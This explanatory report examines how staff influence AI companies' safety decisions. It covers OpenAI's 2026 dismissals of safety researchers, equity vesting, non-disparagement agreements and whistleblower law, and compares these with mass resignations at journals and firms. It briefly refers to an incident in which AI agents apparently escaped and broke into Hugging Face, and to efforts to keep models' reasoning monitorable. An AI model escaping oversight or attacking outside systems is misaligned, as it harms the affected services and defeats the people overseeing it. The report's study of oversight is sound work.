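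OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company had a lot of internal debate but ultimately based its policy positions on what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also reacting to a political backlash and the recent safety incidents. They had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

Employees who say they changed a policy have a reason to exaggerate their part, and a company has a reason to present its decisions as its own. The donation is better evidence of staff influence than the change on state laws, because researchers had criticized that group and Brockman then withheld money from it. The change on state laws has too many other possible causes to be attributed to staff. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington,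 which suggests that outsiders noticed their influence, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

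OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work depended on (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not publish details of what any of them had done.

The three replied a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press and gave an account of each case:

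- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. He said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
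- **Balesni** was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to human inspection. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", ABC News reported.

The letter's signers said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside groups. They ended with the 2023 slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

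OpenAI stood by its account the next day, writing that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It also denied abandoning its commitment on outside auditors, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

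Both sides could be partly right. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, so Korbak could have broken a written policy while doing what his managers had treated as normal. OpenAI also has good reasons to guard its secrets, and employment law may limit what it can say about former staff. But because OpenAI hasn't given details, other employees can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals. Someone whose job involves talking to outside evaluators may now tell them less, even if OpenAI never wanted that.

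Earlier cases help only a little in judging this one. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported. Aschenbrenner later said his supposed leak was a safety document he had checked for sensitive details before sending it to outside researchers. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an accusation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

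These cases would worry a safety researcher, but they are too few to establish retaliation. A better test would be whether OpenAI also dismissed people who handled information similarly but had not raised concerns or worked with outside evaluators, which only OpenAI has the records to check.

The claim that staff are now afraid is also hard to verify, because it comes from three people with a grievance and frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm it publicly. David Robinson had already resigned when he criticized OpenAI's culture that same month.

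### When scarce skills give staff influence

The best AI researchers are in very short supply, and some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers. In Clark, Golder and Golder's model, such researchers have leverage because they can leave easily and their employer badly needs them.

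Scarcity alone does not explain the results, though. Google's researchers were at least as sought-after in 2026 as in 2018, but they stopped the renewal of a military contract in 2018 and failed to prevent another in 2026. Agreeing with them had become harder for Google. In 2018 it gave up a small contract, whereas in 2026 it would have been refusing a government that was already in a public fight with Anthropic over the same issue. Brockman's donation was similarly easy to cancel, and endorsing the July letter committed OpenAI and Anthropic to very little by itself.

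Employees' influence also depends on acting together. OpenAI could dismiss three safety specialists in a week without endangering its next model, but it could not have survived losing nearly all its staff in November 2023. None of the later letters threatened a mass departure, so leaders had to guess how many signers would leave if ignored. In 2025, Google removed its promise not to use AI for weapons and learned that most signers would not leave.

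Safety staff have the most influence when the engineers who train the company's models back them, because a company in a hurry can more easily do without safety researchers than without those engineers. Many people who train models signed the July letter, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI group.

That support may become less effective. The signers of the July letter expected AI to take over much of AI research soon. If they are right, companies will need fewer of the people who now have the most power to object. Executives will then worry less about threats to resign, just as the decisions become more dangerous.

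## Pay and contracts that discourage leaving or speaking

Executives can more easily ignore a threat to resign if leaving would cost the employee millions of dollars. AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, which people earn over several years and can rarely sell. Until 2024, OpenAI also told departing staff to promise not to criticize the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned.

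### What an employee gives up by leaving

A company usually grants a new employee shares that vest, or become hers, gradually. If she leaves, she keeps the vested shares and forfeits the rest. Many companies also have a "cliff", an initial period before any shares vest. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) explains that under the usual one-year cliff, the first 25% of a four-year grant vests on the first anniversary. An employee who leaves after 11 months therefore gets no shares.

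Suppose an engineer receives a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, and she leaves after 18 months:

| | Share price unchanged | Share price tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole grant | $4 million | $12 million |
| Vested shares she keeps | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Unvested shares she forfeits | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |

The forfeited shares are pay for work she has not yet done, so her real loss depends on what her next job pays. Suppose a competitor offers her $1 million a year in new shares. If her current employer's share price has not changed, she loses nothing by moving. If it has tripled, she gives up $3 million a year for two and a half years and gets $1 million a year instead, a loss of $5 million. Vesting therefore discourages departures most at companies whose value has risen sharply since employees joined, which tends to happen when commercialization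 is going well.

These sums are realistic for a leading AI company. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). A few very large packages may raise that average.

### Why a share sale can make leaving easier

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market. Staff mostly have to wait for a tender offer, like the one in progress when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share in a later offer. Only people who had received their stock units more than two years earlier could sell, and they had until December 24 to decide.

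Under that rule, the engineer in the example could not sell any of her $4.5 million in vested shares after 18 months. If she stayed another six months and the price held, she would have $6 million and could sell some or all of it in the next offer. A researcher who loses faith in her company after 18 months therefore has a strong reason to wait before leaving.

Once she has sold, the money can make it easier for her to leave. She would still forfeit $6 million in unvested shares, but most people need a second $6 million much less than the first. She could afford to take a job at a nonprofit or spend a year without working. A company that arranges a sale to keep its staff happy may therefore also help some of them resign.

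In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. They averaged roughly $11 million each. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 people sold the maximum. In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, in a deal that valued the company at $852 billion (CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*).

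Few employees had this freedom in 2025. Fore put OpenAI's workforce at 4,000 in February 2026, so the 600 sellers, some of whom had already left, equalled about 15% of that number. Because of the two-year rule, the sellers had also joined early. They may remember OpenAI's original promises best, and can now most easily afford to resign over them.

### Vesting terms and public offerings in 2026

Competition for staff has made it cheaper to quit soon after joining. OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the time employees must work before any of their equity vests, from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, and xAI made a similar change, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the change would encourage new employees to take risks. Curi reported that the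 most sought-after researchers can also negotiate favorable vesting schedules. The most influential employees may therefore lose the least by leaving.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no vested shares. If his shares had vested evenly from his first day, he would have left with a twelfth of a four-year grant.

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in stock that he could not legally sell until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period, called a lockup, had ended. The stock made up a huge part of his wealth. Even so, the day after leaving he wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued, and he advised former colleagues to sell when they could. Other former employees may be less willing to criticize a company when most of their savings depend on its share price, even if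 no contract stops them.

A public offering eventually lets staff sell shares on any trading day. Anthropic filed for one in October 2026 and planned to include some existing stockholders' shares in the sale. *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026), a guide from an investment services firm, gives November 19 as the first day of trading. Lockups commonly last about six months, so if that date is right and Anthropic's lockup is typical, many of its employees could first sell freely in spring 2027. OpenAI was still weighing an offering when it bought back shares in August. Resignations may rise after either company's lockup ends, even without a new dispute.

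### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vesting rewards people for staying, but OpenAI's exit agreements put shares at risk that people had already earned. In the letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to departing staff, it told anyone with vested units, its equivalent of shares, to sign a legal release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The person who signed agreed to:

- make no disparaging statements intended to harm the reputation of OpenAI or its officers, directors or investors, with no end date
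- keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family
- give up legal claims against OpenAI, including claims of retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed
- return the units and pay OpenAI's legal costs if it proved a breach.

In return, the person kept the vested units. OpenAI offered no extra money, although companies usually pay severance for a promise like this. People who signed could still give information to government agencies, but they gave up any money an agency might win for them.

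OpenAI also had leverage because it controlled the tender offers. Former employees who kept their units but could not take part in a sale would have had no practical way to turn them into cash. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in some offers OpenAI had let former staff sell only $2 million of shares, compared with $10 million for current employees.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign because he wanted to be free to criticize OpenAI later. He estimated that the units he was giving up were worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts their value at nearly $2 million. If both figures are right, his family would have had at most about $350,000 left. The Decoder reported that he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed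 when he joined. He could say that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, but he could not fully explain why.

Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced their departures. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her article as saying that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision for doing so should never have been in its documents.

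Altman's first point may be true, but it is little evidence of whether the threat worked, because a company never has to take anything back if nearly everyone signs and then stays quiet.

Altman also said he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Documents leaked to Vox the following week cast doubt on this because, according to Gizmodo, he and other executives had signed papers containing the equity provisions. OpenAI had also given some people only a week to sign. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew, since a chief executive can sign a long agreement without reading every clause. Todor Markov, who later joined the court filing by former employees, accused him in a 2025 declaration of lying to staff about how much he had known, Fortune reported.

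Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on May 23 OpenAI told former employees it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his. Quartz reported that the company also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release people who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee, as it might do when a senior person leaves after a dispute. Some of the best-informed former staff may therefore still be unable to speak freely.

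OpenAI made this safety-related reform within a week of the first report. The change cost the company almost nothing, and the old policy was embarrassing and hard to defend to people it wanted to hire.

### What has changed since 2024

In June 2024 OpenAI said that former employees could take part in its share sales on the same terms as current employees. Former staff sold shares in both of the large sales of 2025 and 2026. Departing staff have also criticized the company more openly, as Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson did.

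Anthropic had used similar clauses on a smaller scale. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so and to raise safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added to its safety policy a promise not to use such terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the terms existed.

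Companies still use confidentiality agreements, which they need to protect trade secrets and security details. But a researcher may be unable to explain why she thinks a model is dangerous without describing an unpublished test. In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, some researchers' contracts also reportedly make them wait before joining a competitor. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuse to enforce such terms.

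### Who the law protects

Whistleblower laws can override a confidentiality agreement, but usually only when certain people report certain subjects to certain recipients. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, as Sayidali and colleagues explain.

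California's SB 53, an AI law that took effect in January 2026, forbids AI companies from punishing covered employees for certain disclosures or using contracts to prevent those disclosures. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell those who use it how they are handling the report.

| Law or proposal | Who it covers | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
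| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | In force |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Workers in any industry | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees of AI companies | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Introduced in May 2025 |
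| Amendment to the annual defense bill | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Nearly the same as in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in June 2026 |

SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many people who might notice a problem. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who trains models but isn't responsible for managing risk could be ineligible, although California's older whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a legal violation.

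The danger must also be catastrophic, which SB 53 defines as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee if she had warned the government that OpenAI's agents might escape and break into Hugging Face, since she might not have been able to name a law that OpenAI was breaking. Under SB 53, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the catastrophic threshold.

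SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not list journalists or independent evaluators. That omission matters for people like Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information. He said the company told him it had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

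The federal proposals would protect more people and more kinds of warning. Both came from Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the amendment with Senator Chris Coons. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes protections. None had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. They thought the amendment had the best chance because it would be part of the defense bill, which Congress has to pass. Their article is advocacy, and Koch, who co-wrote it, helps AI whistleblowers, but its central point is sound. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal, so a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would not cover warnings about them.

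A broader law would still leave most of the resignation statements unprotected. Leike's complaint about computing power and Robinson's about a rushed culture described no specific danger, and both men addressed the public. Lawmakers have some reason for this limit, because a company could not keep any secrets if every disagreement about priorities justified disclosing them. But a company that gradually neglects safety may never do anything specific enough to report. Employees can more easily report a broken safety commitment if the company had put it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow, because breaking it could then be a violation.

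### A distorted record of why people leave

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and replied "no comment" when asked why. A count of public complaints taken that March would not have included him. By the time he testified to the Senate in September, OpenAI had released most former staff from their agreements.

The secrecy clause made silence especially hard to interpret, because people who had agreed to stay silent could not safely say so. Some outsiders asked former employees directly, as in an online discussion called *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*, but a refusal to answer could mean either that the person had signed or that she valued her privacy.

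Non-disparagement agreements can distort the public record of why people leave. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 40 over safety and 60 for other reasons. If half of each group explain themselves publicly, 20 of the 50 statements mention safety, which matches the true share of 40%. If an agreement silences all but two of the safety group, only two of 32 statements mention safety, or about 6%. If the company then drops the agreement, the record may overstate safety's share, because people who leave for better pay rarely write about it publicly. For example, if 20 people from the safety group and six of the others explain themselves, 77% of the statements mention safety, though the true share is still 40%.

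The rise in public criticism of OpenAI after May 2024 is poor evidence of how quickly staff opinion worsened, because some of the increase came from people who were newly free to speak. Piper said she was confident that OpenAI had released almost everyone who had signed, and most of them made no immediate public comment. They may have had nothing critical to say, but many still held shares in the company or worked in an industry where OpenAI was a possible employer or customer.

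Pay can also delay departures, which makes their causes harder to identify. A researcher who decides in March to leave may stay until her shares vest in June and a tender offer closes in October. If the company dissolves a safety team in September, outsiders will probably blame that decision for her resignation. An interviewer could learn more by asking when she decided to go and how much money she would have lost by leaving that day.

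## How other organizations fared when mission and money divided them

OpenAI and Anthropic are hybrid organizations, which pursue both a social mission and commercial income. Bolivian microfinance lenders, which make small loans to market traders and others whom ordinary banks turn away, were trying to do the same in the 1990s. Large groups have also resigned from academic journals, a political magazine and two technology companies since 2001. Most of these disputes are old enough that we know what happened afterward to the organizations and the people who left.

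### Two lenders with different recruits

Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two of the Bolivian lenders in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010). BancoSol became a commercial bank in 1992, building on the experience of a nonprofit called PRODEM. By 1996 it had more clients than any other microfinance organization in Latin America, according to *BancoSol* (1996), a study of its growth. Caja Los Andes, which also grew out of a nonprofit, opened in 1995.

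BancoSol and Los Andes both needed loan officers, and hardly anyone had done that job before. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes politically radical social workers who had not expected to work in a bank, and bankers who had not expected to hold meetings in a crowded market. BancoSol hired people with experience in either social work or banking, hoped they would learn the other, and emphasized its mission in training. Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with little work experience and taught them to make loans carefully and efficiently.

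BancoSol's staff split into camps. People from social work suspected the bankers of caring too little about borrowers, while the bankers thought their colleagues were careless about costs and repayment. Many loan officers left, and the bank's growth stalled. Los Andes had fewer fights and kept growing. Battilana and Dorado concluded that a shared identity keeps rival groups from forming, and that hiring and training are the most important early ways to build that identity, though they can only partly reduce the tension.

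The training at Los Andes may have helped because a well-judged loan serves both the mission and the lender's income. The borrower gets money she can afford to repay, and the lender gets it back. An employee who takes pride in making such loans rarely has to choose between the two goals.

Two lenders are a small sample, and they differed in more than their recruits, since BancoSol was older and much larger. The 1996 study found that BancoSol still concentrated on small loans to tiny businesses, but that rapid growth was already straining its informal culture. A later case study, *Banco Solidario S.A* (2005), attributed the bank's decline by mid-2000, when Bolivia was in an economic slump, to both internal and external causes.

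BancoSol recovered from its costly conflict under new managers, and by 2004 it had the best rating of any institution in Bolivia's financial system. It had more than 4,400 employees in March 2026, according to GABV's *BancoSol certified Top Employer 2026 for second consecutive year* (2026). Los Andes had fewer conflicts but did not stay independent. It became part of a German banking group, which sold it to a larger Bolivian bank in 2016.

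Losing loan officers can hurt a lender even when they aren't leaving in protest. Research described in a World Bank blog post found that when loan officers were absent, their clients became 20% less likely to get a new loan, mostly because fewer applied, and 18% more likely to default. Some of the lender's business evidently depended on borrowers' relationships with individual loan officers, which replacements could not take over immediately.

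### The editors of *Machine Learning*

Academic journals are useful for studying mass resignations because editors do most of the essential work, often unpaid, while a publisher usually owns the title. Editors who leave together can start a competing journal and see whether authors follow.

In 2001 *Machine Learning* was the leading journal in its field, and its publisher, Kluwer, charged institutions $1,050 a year for it. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, had founded the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) the year before. According to JMLR's history, resignations from *Machine Learning* began in July 2001, and several board members discussed them at a workshop. JMLR then invited the whole board to join, and Michael Jordan, a professor at Berkeley, organized a joint letter.

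On October 8, Jordan (2001) sent out a letter signed by forty people, under the title *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. They objected that subscription fees cut off researchers who could not pay, and that authors received none of the money. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who 25 years later urged safety-minded staff to leave AI companies. The *Boston Globe* counted 39 resignations, about two-thirds of the board, but may have left out Kaelbling, who had resigned in 2000.

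Within a week, the journal's executive editor replied in *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation* (Holte, 2001) that access had improved greatly over the previous 12 months. Authors could now post papers on their own websites, and Kluwer made each paper free online from its acceptance until it appeared in print. Kluwer (2001) promised to keep supporting the journal and to hold the price for individuals at $120.

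The *Globe* reported that Kluwer had lifted its ban on authors posting their papers only after the mass resignation. Holte's dates are probably more reliable, since he was describing rules already in force five days after the letter. Even by his account, Kluwer made the changes after JMLR had opened, so it may have been responding to the new competitor. The concessions were limited. Thomas Dietterich, one of the signers, later called the result a "partial victory" because the journal's papers became free a year after publication, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018).

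Holte had told the *Globe* that JMLR had no history and could not call itself the field's flagship until it proved it could attract many excellent papers. It did so quickly, coming first among 74 AI journals in the 2002 rankings of how often journals' articles are cited. By 2012 it was eighth of 108 and *Machine Learning* was 33rd, according to *An efficient journal* (2012). By 2022 JMLR was publishing more than 250 papers a year (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022).

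The editors could take the journal's reputation with them because it depended largely on them. Some authors withdrew papers from *Machine Learning* and gave them to JMLR. JMLR also cost very little to start. It charged no fees, had no income and went years without a bank account. MIT Press lost money on the printed edition and stopped publishing it after 2004, but this did little harm because most people read the journal online.

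### From *Lingua* to *Glossa*

In October 2015, all six editors and all 31 board members of the linguistics journal *Lingua* resigned. They had asked its publisher, Elsevier, to cut the fee for making an article free to read, from €1,800 to €400. The executive editor, Johan Rooryck, explained in a message headed *Elsevier's Addressing the resignation of the Lingua editorial board* that they also wanted the editors to own the journal collectively. Elsevier might have compromised on the fee but would not give up ownership of the journal.

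The editors had prepared carefully. In *A behind-the-scenes look at the mass resignations at Lingua* (Samson, 2015), associate editor Anne-Michelle Tessier said that Rooryck had first raised the idea almost two years earlier. Once he had a practical plan, the group acted within about six weeks. Dutch universities and a national research agency agreed to pay for the new journal for five years (UC Santa Cruz Linguistics, *LINGUA → GLOSSA*, 2015). The editors' contracts barred them from working for a competitor, so they had to wait until January to run the new journal (UC San Diego Library, 2015).

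*Glossa* began work on January 1, 2016, with the same editors and board, as *Lingua wird Glossa!* (Paul and Vanden Wyngaerd, 2015) had announced. It published its 1,000th article in August 2024, according to *Glossa Publishes its 1000th Article* (Clemente Vega, 2024).

*Lingua* also continued, with an interim editor. *Checking on the zombies* (von Fintel, 2016) found that authors had submitted all 49 of the peer-reviewed articles it had published so far that year before the old team left, and that the old team had accepted 36 of them. An organization can rely on the work of departed staff for months, so its output soon after a mass resignation is a poor measure of how much it has lost. An AI company could similarly release a model after losing the safety researchers who had done most of the tests.

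### How often breakaway journals succeed

*Glossa* and JMLR are famous successes, but most other breakaway journals have had less attention. *When Editors Revolt*, by van Walsum, Matthias and colleagues, lists 39 cases between 1989 and 2025 in which editors resigned as a group and founded a competing journal. It describes the evidence about what happened afterward as mostly anecdotal, and it leaves out editors who resigned and never started a new journal.

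The Scholarly Kitchen's *Splitting the Difference* (2013) compared ten pairs of old and new journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Six of the new journals scored higher than their older counterparts had at the time of the split, and four scored lower. Inside Higher Ed reported that Todd Carpenter, who made the comparison, thought the wider effect of these revolts on publishing seemed "quite muted".

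In *The Diverging Fates of Breakaway and Zombie Journals*, Siler (2025) studied journal splits in linguistics, mathematics and bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. The new journals quickly took market share from the old ones, which published less, received fewer citations and attracted less prominent authors. In linguistics and bibliometrics, authors in China filled many of the places that Europeans and North Americans had left. Benjamin Schneider's theory would predict something similar for a company, where the people who arrive after a split may differ from those who left.

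A journal does not always shrink when its editors leave. The editors of *NeuroImage* left Elsevier in 2023 to found *Imaging Neuroscience*. Within two and a half years, the new journal was publishing more articles than all but one other journal in the field, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *So Is the Essence of a Journal Portable* (2026). But van Walsum and colleagues noted that, according to Elsevier, *NeuroImage* was also publishing more, with a slight fall in citations.

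Founding a new organization can also recreate the old dispute. The board of *K-Theory*, a mathematics journal, resigned in 2007, partly over its publisher's prices, and the *Journal of K-Theory* replaced it. Seven years later, 16 of the new journal's 19 editors went on strike because its owner and chief editor, Anthony Bak, would not hand over profits he had promised for scientific activities. Open Access Directory's *Journal declarations of independence* reports that they resigned and founded a third journal under a nonprofit foundation. Cambridge University Press then stopped publishing Bak's journal.

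### A magazine and two technology companies

*The New Republic*, an American political magazine, had lost money for years when Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, bought it in 2012. In December 2014 he replaced its editor, Franklin Foer, and his chief executive announced plans to halve the number of issues and turn the magazine into a digital media company. About two-thirds of the people on the editorial masthead resigned within days. Many were contributing editors with other jobs, so the share of full-time staff who left was smaller.

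The magazine had to cancel its next issue, but Hughes did not bring Foer back or drop his plan. He hired new writers, failed to make the magazine profitable, and sold it in early 2016. The writers who resigned took their skills and reputations to other publications, but the owner kept the title and a century of back issues. *The New Republic* still publishes political journalism, so readers may disagree about whether the resignations saved anything.

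The disputes at Basecamp and Twitter were not over safety. Basecamp, a small software company, banned political discussion on its internal message boards in April 2021, after staff argued bitterly over a list of customers' names that some employees had found funny. Its founders also abolished staff committees and offered up to six months' pay to anyone who wanted to leave. At least 20 of about 57 employees accepted within days, the newsletter Platformer reported. One founder apologized for how the week had gone, but the company kept the new rules and hired replacements.

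Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees. He then told the rest to commit to long hours at "high intensity" or leave with three months' pay, and gave them until the next afternoon to decide. About 1,200 more people left, according to the *New York Times*, or roughly a third of the remaining staff. Musk relaxed his ban on remote work as the deadline approached but did not withdraw the ultimatum. The site stayed online, though many people had expected it to fail within days.

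Both companies paid people to leave, whereas OpenAI's old exit agreements put at risk shares that departing employees had already earned. Some who took the money may have wanted to leave anyway. Staying was also weak evidence of agreement, since a Twitter engineer on a work visa could have lost the right to live in the United States by resigning.

### The cases compared

| Organization | The dispute | Who left | Could they take the essential asset? | Did leaders reverse course? | Where the mission survived |
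|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BancoSol, 1990s | Social work or banking as the model for lending | Many loan officers, over several years | Partly: they knew the borrowers, but the bank had the capital | New managers changed its strategy from 2000 | At BancoSol |
| *Machine Learning*, 2001 | Subscription prices and access | 40 editors, about two-thirds of the board | Yes, except for the title | Partly | At JMLR, and to a lesser extent at the old journal |
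| *Journal of K-Theory*, 2014 | The owner's use of profits | 16 of 19 editors (84%) | Yes, except for the title | No, and its publisher dropped it | At a new nonprofit journal |
| *The New Republic*, 2014 | The editor's removal and a digital strategy | About two-thirds of the editorial masthead | Partly: they had the talent, but not the title | No, but the owner sold it 14 months later | At other publications and, arguably, under the new owner |
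| *Lingua*, 2015 | Fees and ownership | All 37 editors and board members | Yes, except for the title | No | At *Glossa* |
| Basecamp, 2021 | Workplace rules | At least 20 of about 57 employees (35%) | No: the software and customers stayed | No | The dispute did not concern the company's mission |
| Twitter, 2022 | A new owner's demand for long hours | About 1,200 of 3,700 employees (32%) | No: the site and its users stayed | Only on remote work | The dispute was mainly about working conditions |

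### Do leavers have to be rare and united?

Plausibly, resignations change an organization only if the people leaving are hard to replace and can leave together. The table offers some support for this. Basecamp and Twitter could carry on without the third of their staff who left, and neither company's leaders conceded much. The editors of *Machine Learning* were much harder to replace, and their publisher loosened its rules.

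However, people can change an organization without leaving together. BancoSol's loan officers left over several years, and their departures still hurt its lending. That change might be the opposite of what the leavers wanted, so the theory is more useful if it covers only leaders' decisions to give way. Even then, Google fits the theory poorly, because it decided in 2018 not to renew its Project Maven contract after only about a dozen resignations. But thousands of employees had signed a letter, and executives may have feared more resignations.

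People who are hard to replace and act together can also fail to get what they want. *Lingua* lost every editor and board member at once, and Elsevier still refused their demands. One reason may be that large publishers sell libraries access to many journals in a single package. A library is unlikely to cancel a package of hundreds because one linguistics journal has got worse, so the editors could damage *Lingua*'s quality much more than Elsevier's income.

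Leaders seem more likely to give way if the departures would take away something they want and can't quickly rebuild. Musk wanted a smaller staff, so a threat to resign gave employees little leverage over him. OpenAI's directors were in the opposite position in 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to join Microsoft.

The *Lingua* and *Machine Learning* cases also suggest that people who fail to change an organization can sometimes continue its mission elsewhere. Their success depends more on whether they can take or rebuild the essential asset than on whether the old leaders need them. The linguists and Elsevier, for example, each managed without the other.

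This comparison probably makes threats look less effective than they are. If a publisher accepts its editors' demands, the editors don't resign, and the case never appears on a list of mass resignations. Retraction Watch's *Editors of semantics journal resign, launch new journal after publisher ‘ultimatum’* (2026) mentions more than 50 cases on its list, but nobody knows how many similar disputes ended without resignations. A better test would start with every group that made a serious demand and record which ones got what they asked for.

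### What carries over to AI companies

AI researchers, like journal editors, take their expertise and reputations with them when they leave. Colleagues may follow a respected researcher to a new laboratory, as authors followed the editors to JMLR. Preparation probably also helps in both settings. JMLR was already running when the board resigned, and the linguists had found money and a publisher before they announced anything. OpenAI's staff had no such plan in 2023 until Microsoft supplied one over a weekend.

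An AI company's most valuable assets are much harder to move. Researchers who resign cannot take its chips or customers. They also can't legally take its model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. They may know how to train a similar model, but doing so would take enormous computing power. JMLR could open without a bank account, whereas Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public.

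That expense limits how independent a new AI company can be. None of the 39 groups of editors in the study by van Walsum and colleagues moved to one of the five largest publishers, and universities took in many of the new journals. The founders of a frontier AI company have no similar institutions to turn to. Anthropic's founders left a company that depended on a technology giant, and their new company depends on money from Google and Amazon. The history of the *Journal of K-Theory* suggests that such founders should settle who controls the money before they begin, when they have the most bargaining power.

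People who leave to test models or study their risks need far less money, and their position is closer to the editors'. They can take much of their knowledge with them, and a nonprofit can pay their salaries. But they may still need a company's permission to examine its most powerful models, whereas *Glossa* needed nothing more from Elsevier.

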